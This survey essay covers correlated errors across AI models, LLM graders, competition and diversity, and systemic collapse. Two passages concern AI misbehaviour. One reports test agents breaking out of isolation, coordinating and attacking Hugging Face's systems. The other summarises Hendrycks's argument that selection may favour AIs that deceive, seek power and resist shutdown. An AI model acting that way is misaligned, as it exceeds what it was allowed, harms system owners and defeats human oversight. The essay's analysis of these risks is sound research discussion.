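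Hatmi then simulates a company of 200 employees. When it adopts AI without safeguards, average errors fall by 38%, but losses in the worst quarters rise by 56%. The simulation assumes that 8% of quarters bring a crisis and that the AI becomes less reliable in those quarters. If the AI's reliability were unrelated to crises, the worst losses would probably rise by less. He calls the result a stress test, not a forecast.

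The simulation also covers only one company. Its employees may all make the same mistake while a rival's employees, who follow a different model, get the answer right. Each company would then be uniform internally but different from its competitors, unless their models tend to be wrong about the same things.

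## Do different AI models fail together?

A user who asks several AI models and takes a vote also needs them to make different mistakes.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same question is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three models each err on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If the models always err together, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the second and third models add nothing. In an intermediate case, half of each model's errors fall on the same 5% of questions, and the other half are independent. The majority is then wrong on 5.8%. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring this below 5%, because they all vote for the wrong answer on the shared 5%.

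### How often do models make the same mistake?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

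| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Buying both models as a safeguard would therefore have given a customer almost no extra protection.

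When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company added 6.6, and a shared basic architecture added 7.6.

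In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group that came from other developers. On both tests,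 $\kappa$ rose with accuracy.

If customers choose the most accurate models, the models that survive competition may therefore be those whose errors overlap most. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so they can fail together less often even when each is a poorer check on the other. For example, two independent models that are each wrong on 30% of questions are both wrong on 9%. If two better models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and the second is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 6%.

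Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, so poor checks matter. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overrate models weaker than themselves, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. In tests with nine graders and 39 other models, Goel and colleagues found that graders favoured models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

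Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who fill the same kind of job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some agreement between employers is desirable, since 20 perfect recruiters would all choose the same quarter and reject everyone else, so the exclusion rate alone doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to shared error.

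### Are the models alike, or are some questions hard?

Like separately written programs, models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Two models each get 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model gets 30 questions wrong, so an analyst who looks only at overall accuracy expects both to be wrong on 9. On average, both are wrong on 13, nearly all of them hard. The 4 extra joint errors come entirely from the difference in difficulty, so an analyst who allows for it finds no excess.

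Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If models that get a four-option question wrong independently pick the most tempting wrong answer three-quarters of the time, and split the rest evenly between the other two, then two such models will pick the same wrong answer about 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the figure for Helm.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any finding of excess agreement depends on two choices by the analyst: what counts as independence, and which models and questions to include. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also worked on Kim and colleagues' study. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a formula from educational testing:

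$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula also accounts for tempting wrong answers. Including difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

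This is inconclusive because analysts can't measure difficulty separately and have to infer it from the models' own results. Suppose ten models from one company all miss the same 20 questions. An analyst who sees only those models will conclude that the questions are hard. If ten models from other companies then answer 15 of the 20 correctly, the failure looks like a weakness of the first company's models. Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. OpenAI's models seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but seemed correlated once the analysis included models from other developers. So an analysis that includes only very similar models can fail to detect their similarity.

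They also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of independence can explain away any amount of agreement. In the extreme case, the analyst gives every question a label such as "models A and B fail, model C succeeds", and the labels account for all the agreement. The analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the data for choosing a definition.

Jo and colleagues conclude that the Helm data can't show whether the models are independent, because the models may be too similar to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face data support a firmer answer, because the models there fall into two clusters that match who developed them and how, rather than which subjects they are good at. Difficulty therefore doesn't account for all of the agreement.

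Goel and colleagues had also considered the objection about difficulty. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty explained little of the rise in similarity with accuracy. Both groups could be right, because difficulty might raise agreement overall without causing agreement to rise with accuracy.

The 13 joint errors do the same damage whatever causes them, but the cause affects whether buying a different model would help. A model built differently could answer some of the 13 questions if they are hard only for models built in the usual way, but not if they are hard for every possible system.

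### Do models from different companies write the same things?

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers to such questions are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

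When Jiang and colleagues asked AI models for a metaphor about time, most answers called time a river and a smaller number called it a weaver. The researchers suggested that such uniformity could narrow human thought.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the time request with 15 newer models and re-examined answers from 43 of the original study's models. Of the new answers, 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. Of the older answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but if anything it understated how concentrated the answers were on one idea. Answers about time were also unusually uniform compared with those for most of the 11 other topics they tried.

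Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores of answers to the same request with those of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally score low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that unrelated answers are not a matched comparison.

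Neither study asked people for metaphors, and plenty of people would also compare time to a river. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that gave creative tasks to both people and models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

Newer models may be getting more varied in the factual claims they make. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, with 200 different wordings for each. They split the answers into 70 million factual claims and used the formula for effective types to calculate the effective number of different claims per topic. Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 scored highest, with an average of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 web pages from a Google search.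 Small models made more varied claims than large ones, and letting a model consult web pages added variety.

This result is welcome to anyone who fears that AI will steadily narrow what people read. But it concerns the variety within each model's answers, and two models could still make the same 2,600 claims. Some of the added claims may also be false, since the count doesn't measure accuracy. Wright and colleagues did find one gap that the models seem to share. On topics from five of eight countries, the models' answers matched English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

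### Which differences predict separate failures?

If models that write alike also fail alike, similar writing would be a useful warning sign. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested this on 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. It measured differences in the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, then compared their errors on ten unrelated tests.

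Their measure uses file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space together than separately. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they share no patterns, the joined text compresses to 220 bytes and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 180 bytes, the distance is 0.67. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the characters in each text, then removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled result explained. The remainder reflects how each model arranges its text, and they take this remainder as a sign of differences in how the models generate text.

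Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It was negative on all ten tests, though only four gave a clear result on their own. The score for shared errors, which works much like $\kappa$, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Even the most different pairs still failed together more often than the study's baseline predicted.

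The similarity in meaning that Jiang and colleagues had measured did not predict shared errors after controlling for accuracy. Similar prose is therefore poor evidence that models fail together, since two models may both compare time to a river and still make different mistakes in algebra.

Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers, because it uses the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, but it doesn't fully account for hard questions. This matters less here than in the leaderboard studies, because the study compares pairs of models with one another and hard questions should raise most pairs' scores. Still, the relationship between writing similarly and failing similarly is modest, and it doesn't show that making a model write differently would make it fail differently.

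### Have people picked up the models' errors?

Shared errors would do more harm if people adopted them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast the probability of future events. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave forecasts for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

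The 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers around 0.5 without any knowledge, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.86$$

even though the forecasts are unrelated. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

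To test whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but its move towards the truth accounted for this shift. Spiro found no clear sign of further influence from the models.

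With so few questions, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The forecasts also came from models released after February 2023, so nobody could have consulted those models by then. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to AI, since the crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. People who know less about a subject may be more willing to copy a chatbot.

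People may also have influenced the models. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's estimates tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as the models' estimates, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these human biases from their training data. After the release, the correlation was −0.28, but five topics are too few for a firm conclusion about either period.

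### Copies and close relatives

Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models trained this way share more weaknesses than the groups of models they learned from.

Copies of a single model are a more extreme case. They have the same training and the same faults, but they don't always give the same answer, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. A vote among copies removes some of this randomness. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another only 20% of the time:

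| Number of copies voting | First question right | Second question right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 10% | 44% |
| 25 | 98% | under 0.1% | 49% |

The vote makes the model more consistent on both questions, but more accurate only on the first. If a fault makes the model wrong most of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote. This fits the programming tests, where voting among programs from one model helped less than voting among programs from several models.

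All these calculations assume that the models answer separately, but AI agents that work at the same time may influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

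These agents were in contact, so a few of the 700 that chose to attack could have drawn in the rest. That figure therefore doesn't measure how often separate agents would make the same error. If 700 of 1,200 agents had chosen to attack without any contact, that would be strong evidence that they react alike.

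## Will competition push users of AI to differ?

A company whose rivals all rely on one AI model might do better with a different one, because it would sometimes be right when they are wrong. Two formal results seem to disagree about whether this advantage is enough to make companies differ. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that rivals may all adopt the same algorithm even when this leaves them all worse off. Raghavan (2024) argued that competition makes users of AI more varied.

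### Two firms and one ranking

In the 2021 model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a program that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters make independent errors. The program is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, with the same errors.

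One of the ranking formulas that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, is simple enough for an example. The probability of a ranking $\pi$ is

$$\Pr[\pi] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\phi^{-d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates that the ranking puts in the wrong order, $\phi$ is the accuracy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three candidates, and only the best one is worth anything to a firm. With an accuracy of 2, a recruiter puts her first 57.1% of the time. With an accuracy of 2.15, the program does so 59.5% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring her depends on what both firms use:

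| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| Firm uses the program | 45.8% | 43.6% |

A firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then has a 43.6% chance, down from 44.2% when both used recruiters. Most warnings about monoculture concern unexpected shocks, but here the shared program does harm even without one.

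The loss comes when the first firm hires the wrong person. The second firm then finds the best candidate 73% of the time if both firms use recruiters, but only 68% of the time if both use the program. With the program, the second firm takes the next name on a ranking that was wrong about the first one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a program with this effect exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either must be better on average than the second name on the same ranking, which makes a second, independent ranking valuable. Second, the later firm to hire must do better when the earlier firm ranks less accurately, because the earlier firm then leaves the best person behind more often. The Mallows model always meets both conditions.

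They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver. For example, 30 drivers might commute to a town by two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 35 minutes, and a narrow bridge, which takes one minute for each driver using it. The bridge comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each journey takes 50 minutes. The council then builds a very short link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. Crossing a bridge never takes more than 30 minutes, so every driver now uses both bridges and avoids the wide roads. The journey now takes 60 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would take 65.

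Like the link, the program is worth using for each firm, but the two do worse overall when both use it. If one firm already has it, buying it too raises the other's chance of hiring the best candidate by 0.2 percentage points and lowers the first firm's by 2.2. Together, they do best when only one has the program. One of them then hires the best candidate 89.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% when both use recruiters and 87.1% when both use the program.

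The harm in this example is small, and it occurs only if the program is slightly better than a recruiter. If the program put the best candidate first more than about 61.7% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it than they were with recruiters. Below about 59.2%, a firm whose rival had the program would keep its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own example, with three firms and four candidates, has an even smaller loss, from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. In another example, with errors that follow a bell curve, the loss is about 4%. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than she produces. But under another standard ranking formula, sharing does no harm, because the second name on an old ranking is as good as the first name on a new one.

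### When copying costs the copier

Raghavan's later model deals with producers who use an AI tool to make things such as advertisements or pictures, and who lose value when others make the same thing. If product $k$ is worth $d_k$ to a single producer and $C_k$ producers make it, each of them earns

$$\frac{d_k}{C_k^{\,\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma = 1$, they share the value equally. A higher $\gamma$ penalizes duplication more harshly, and in the extreme case only a unique product earns anything.

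If each producer could get anything it liked from the tool, the tool wouldn't make them alike. Raghavan therefore assumes that a prompt can change how often the tool gives each answer, but can't reverse which of two answers is more common. Suppose the tool gives salmon more often than swordfish when asked for a fish whose name begins with S. Under this assumption, a user can reword the request until the two are equally likely, but can't make swordfish more likely.

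He tested this on six small language models with 11 prompts, some of which asked for answers nobody else would think of. He ran each prompt at three temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses words. The order of the answers changed, so the assumption isn't strictly true. But the order changed much less between prompts than between models, and a standard sorting method, given only these differences, grouped all the results correctly by model. Elaborate prompts can probably have a larger effect, as when Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as various ordinary people.

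Raghavan illustrates the model with two producers who share a tool and two products, worth 3 and 2. A producer with no rival would always make the first. If the rival makes the first product with probability $p$, making it too earns $3(1-p) + 1.5p$ on average, while making the second earns $2p + (1-p)$. These are equal when $p = 0.8$, so in equilibrium, where neither producer can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both make the first product 80% of the time. Customers would be better off at 60%:

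| Chance that each producer makes the first product | Average value of the different products on sale |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 |
| 80% (equilibrium) | 3.6 |
| 60% (best for customers) | 3.8 |

Competition pushes producers most of the way toward differing from one another, but not all the way. A producer who duplicates the first product still earns 1.5, all of it taken from the rival, and customers get nothing new. Rival radio stations that play the same format likewise divide an audience without offering listeners anything new.

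In Raghavan's model, adding producers or penalizing duplication more harshly never makes the equilibrium less diverse, and the equilibrium is never more diverse than the social optimum. The equilibrium matches the optimum when only unique products earn anything. Raghavan also proves that the equilibrium always provides at least half of the greatest possible value.

### Scattergories

To test the theory, Raghavan had the six models play Scattergories, a party game where players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter. An answer scores only if it is valid and nobody else gives it. Selfish play is already optimal under this rule, so he relaxed it to let players with the same valid answer share a point. He used 25 letter-category pairs, and a seventh model judged whether answers were valid.

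In the first experiment, up to 15 players shared one model, and each could choose only the temperature. Higher temperatures gave more varied answers but also more mistakes. As the number of players grew, they did best at higher temperatures. The equilibrium temperature, where one existed, was never higher than the temperature that was best for the group. The difference in points between the two was small, well within the factor of two that the theory allows.

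Competition also changed which model was best. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5, but Phi-3.5 did better with enough players. At high temperatures, much of Llama's variety came from invalid answers, while Phi had more different valid answers to draw on. When players could choose between the two models, a single player picked Llama, but a clear majority picked Phi in larger groups.

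Llama 3.2 was weaker than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, but a few players in a large group still gained by using it. Raghavan found something similar when four image models designed app icons for customers who chose the icon closest to what they had in mind. The best image model didn't take the whole market, and the icons became more varied as more producers joined.

These are small models in artificial contests designed to reward difference. The results support the prediction that rewarding difference produces variety, but they can't show how many real markets reward it.

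### Who bears the cost of being alike?

The two theories conflict less than they appear to. In both, a user that resembles others bears part of the resulting harm, and someone else bears the rest. They differ on whether the user's share is large enough to change its choice.

In the hiring example, the second firm to buy the program gains 1.2 percentage points from better first choices and loses 1.0 from sharing its rival's errors, so it buys the program even though its rival loses 2.2. In the product example, a producer whose rival always makes the first product earns 1.5 by copying and 2 by making the second, so its own lower earnings discourage copying. Raghavan leaves out markets in which producers gain from being alike, such as those where customers want products that work together. In those markets, competition would push everyone towards the same design, as it did with the two tractors.

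Competition can push firms in the same industry to differ or to act alike. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, assume that all firms score applicants with the same program and ask whom they should interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one person. One applicant has a 90% chance of passing any firm's interview and another has a 60% chance. If both firms interview the stronger applicant, each has a 45% chance of hiring her, because she can accept only one offer. A firm that interviews the other applicant has a 60% chance of hiring. The firms therefore do better by interviewing different people, even though they have the same scores. Together they can then expect 1.5 hires instead of 0.9.

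Baek and colleagues find that this selfish spreading comes close to the best possible result when there are many firms and each does few interviews. But a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant, and learning this from its own records could take hundreds of observations. They conclude that the hiring platform would have to publish the information. So a user that is losing out may not change its behavior if it can't see why.

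### Can language models differ when it pays?

Companies may also leave the choice itself to AI systems, which then have to recognise that being different pays and manage to do it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 models and 301 people with requests such as naming a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and others earned one for differing. The researchers then calculated how often two players gave the same answer:

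| Reward | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Rewarding the models for differing cut agreement between copies by more than half, but copies still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. With the reward, agreement varied widely between models. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time, no less than without the reward.

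It is difficult for a program to differ from an exact copy of itself without randomness. Two identical programs that always give their best answer will match every time, while two players who each pick a letter at random will match once in 26 tries on average. Many models wrote that they should choose something obscure, but two copies looking for an obscure city may find the same one. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement fell to 12% between copies and 4% between different models. So the models could produce much more variety than they did without that instruction.

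The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned step by step were better at differing, but newer models may still struggle. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested some of these on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they don't. With reasoning switched on and payoffs that favoured one option, there were 65 of 72 versions of the request for which Gemma 4 made the same choice in all 40 replies. The uneven payoffs gave it some reason to prefer that option, but an opponent who knew this pattern could beat it every time.

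### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

In those games nothing changes after the players choose, whereas in a market a popular supplier runs out of capacity and raises its prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with these features. Fifty AI agents each had one load to send every day for 30 days and ranked three of 20 trucking companies. Each load went to its agent's highest-ranked company that had room left. Companies that had to turn loads away raised their prices the next day.

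On the first day, the three most popular companies received 79% of first choices on average. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite when given the same set of companies. By the end of the month, the top three's share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, still above the 18% that random choice would give. When the favourites were full, loads went to companies with few or no reviews, and some of these built up good ratings. Slower price changes delayed the spread of choices but led to much the same result, so limited capacity was the main cause.

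This correction raised the average price by about 80% and halved the shippers' gain from trade. It was also unreliable, because in some simulated markets the top three still had more than 60% at the end.

Changing the rules so that the platform displayed how much room each company had left that day worked much better. The top three's final share averaged 29%, against 46% without the display, and the shippers' gain doubled. This agrees with Baek and colleagues' conclusion that users need to see where the crowd is. Using a mix of the three developers' models had no clear effect, presumably because the models' top choice was already the same.

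Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as an upper limit, because the agents' instructions differed only in their priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would set up their agents differently. The simulation may also overstate recovery, because no trucking company could go bankrupt. In a real market, some unpopular companies might close before the favourites filled up.

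### Who pays for protection against a rare shock?

The trucking companies' customers felt the effects of crowding every day. A rare shock has no such daily effects, but it can still reward a firm for being different. Suppose ten firms deliver medicines, and each can run on model A, which earns it \$100,000 a year, or model B, which earns it \$95,000. Each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in A stops every firm that uses it for the whole year. A firm on A then averages \$98,000 a year. A firm on B matches that only if it earns an extra \$150,000 in a year when A fails. If the firms on B can together earn an extra \$450,000 by serving the stranded customers, three firms can use B without averaging less than they would on A.

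So competition could in principle preserve some variety against rare shocks, and a firm has the most to gain when it is the only one that differs. But there is a 67% chance that A runs for 20 years without the fault, and a firm on B may not last that long if it earns 5% less than its rivals every year. Its managers also have to guess the 2% annual chance of the fault, which nobody can estimate well for a fault that has never happened. If the government caps prices in an emergency, or if firms on B can't expand quickly, they may never earn the \$450,000.

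Even if the reward comes, it may be smaller than the benefit to society. A patient who gets a medicine during the failure may value it at far more than its price. Raghavan's model counts only the value of the demand that producers meet, and he suggests some of the value of diversity may go to people outside the market.

Customers may also reward only visible differences, like those between the shoes that shared a weak sole. In the first Scattergories experiment, competition made the answers more varied while every player kept using the same model. When players could choose their model, competition spread them over two designs, but they chose to get unusual answers, and any protection against a failure was a by-product.

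The same gap appears in the freight market. A platform that considered only crowding or shippers' gains would have no clear reason to keep the mixture of three developers' models. But with that mixture, about two-thirds of the shippers could still book their trucks if one developer's model failed for a week.

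## Could the loss of diversity lead to a catastrophe?

If every shipper relied on one AI model and it failed for a week, the goods would arrive a week late. The corn blight of 1970 and the recent computer outages did more damage, but people recovered within a year or so. Some writers fear an irreversible collapse that spreads through most of the world. Lost diversity could contribute by making many systems fail together and by leaving people with no alternatives afterwards.

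### The fragile world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Manheim hypothesises that civilisation could collapse even without a black ball, because white and grey ones can accumulate until society depends on a vast number of connected systems. He argues that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

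One of his examples is the family farm, which once depended on the family, a blacksmith and draft animals. A farmer in trouble could often borrow from a neighbour who was doing better. A modern farm may depend on satellites to guide its machines, chips to run them, and distant servers to calculate when to water the corn. If the servers fail, the neighbours probably have the same problem on the same day.

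Farmers adopt the new methods because they are more efficient, and each farmer has limited reason to pay for protection. A business that fails can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure ruins its customers. Manheim therefore considers the resilience of the whole system a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Markets usually provide too little of such goods.

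Meanwhile, it becomes harder to return to older systems because the old equipment and skills disappear. Old software may run only on a new computer that imitates an old one, so the fallback depends on the system it was meant to replace. A serious fault can also go unnoticed through many versions of a program. By the time it causes a failure, the last safe version may be four or five versions back.

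Manheim thinks rare failures add to the danger, because frequent ones would expose a weakness while people could still fix it. Suppose a town replaces its hand pumps with an automatic water system, and the pumps stay usable for 20 years. If the new system fails during that time, the town uses the pumps and decides to keep maintaining them. If it first fails after the pumps have rusted away, the town has no water.

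| Chance that the system fails in a given year | Chance that it first fails after the pumps have gone, within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

A system that fails about every ten years will usually fail while the pumps still work, but one that fails about once a century will usually fail after they have stopped working. Moderate spending on reliability can therefore make a disaster more likely, though spending enough makes one very unlikely.

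Manheim accepts that several large failures would almost never coincide if they were independent, so his argument for collapse depends on failures being correlated. Firms outsource work to the cheapest specialist, and economies of scale may leave only one. The pigment factory was an extreme case, but he cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing in which 12 to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

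He names three assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- At least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, keeps becoming more efficient and less resilient.
- Economic growth doesn't make resources so abundant that people can easily afford robust systems.
- Weaknesses remain hard enough to find that some failures come as a surprise.

### When every part has to work

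Manheim's basic model is a system that stops if any of its $N$ parts fails. If part $i$ fails with probability $F_i$, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i)$$

If parts fail independently, the chance that they all work is the product of each part's chance of working. A system that needs all of its 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, has about a 9.5% chance of failing that year. With 1,000 such parts, the chance is 63%.

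Backups can reduce this risk enormously. Suppose each part has a backup as reliable as itself, and the system stops only if a part and its backup both fail. The benefit then depends on how often they fail for the same reason:

| Backup for each part | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one that always fails with the original | 9.5% | 63% |
| One that shares a tenth of the original's failures | 1.0% | 9.6% |
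| One that fails independently | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A system of 1,000 parts with fairly different backups is about as risky as a system of 100 parts with no backups. A system can therefore grow more complex without becoming riskier if its backups improve fast enough.

The model also treats every part as essential. A farmer who loses contact with her irrigation servers can water by guesswork and will probably still harvest something. If each failed part destroys 1% of the harvest instead of all of it, the average loss with 100 parts falls from 9.5% to 0.1%.

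Correlation doesn't make a system of this kind fail more often. If the 100 parts always failed together, the system would fail in only one year in a thousand. Correlation is dangerous when separate systems could otherwise help each other. Suppose ten regions each have a food system with a 9.5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in the same year about once in 16 billion years. If the ten systems share one of their hundred parts, they all fail in the same year about once in a thousand years, although each region's risk is still 9.5%.

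### Selection among AI systems

Two prominent arguments about AI also describe competition leading to an outcome people can't undo, but neither depends on systems becoming alike. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Darwin's theory to AI. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since users customise them, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies copy whatever works.

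Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI systems with few restraints, because they have more options. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law can do more than one told never to break it. Even if some developers build well-behaved systems, he expects others to build systems with fewer restraints that outcompete them. The most successful systems may then deceive people, seek power and resist attempts to switch them off.

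Selection can't work without variety, and he argues that a varied population of AI systems would be more resilient, for the same reason a mixed crop is. That resilience would be a problem for people trying to control the population.

Selection also uses up variety. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that a population adapts at a rate proportional to its variation. Suppose AI systems are split equally between two designs. The number of systems using the first stays constant, while the number using the second grows by 20% a month. The average growth rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.9 percentage points in the first month. Once nine-tenths of the systems use the second design, the rate rises by only 0.3 points a month, and it stops rising once they all do. Selection can continue only if developers and users keep producing new variants, which Hendrycks expects them to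 do.

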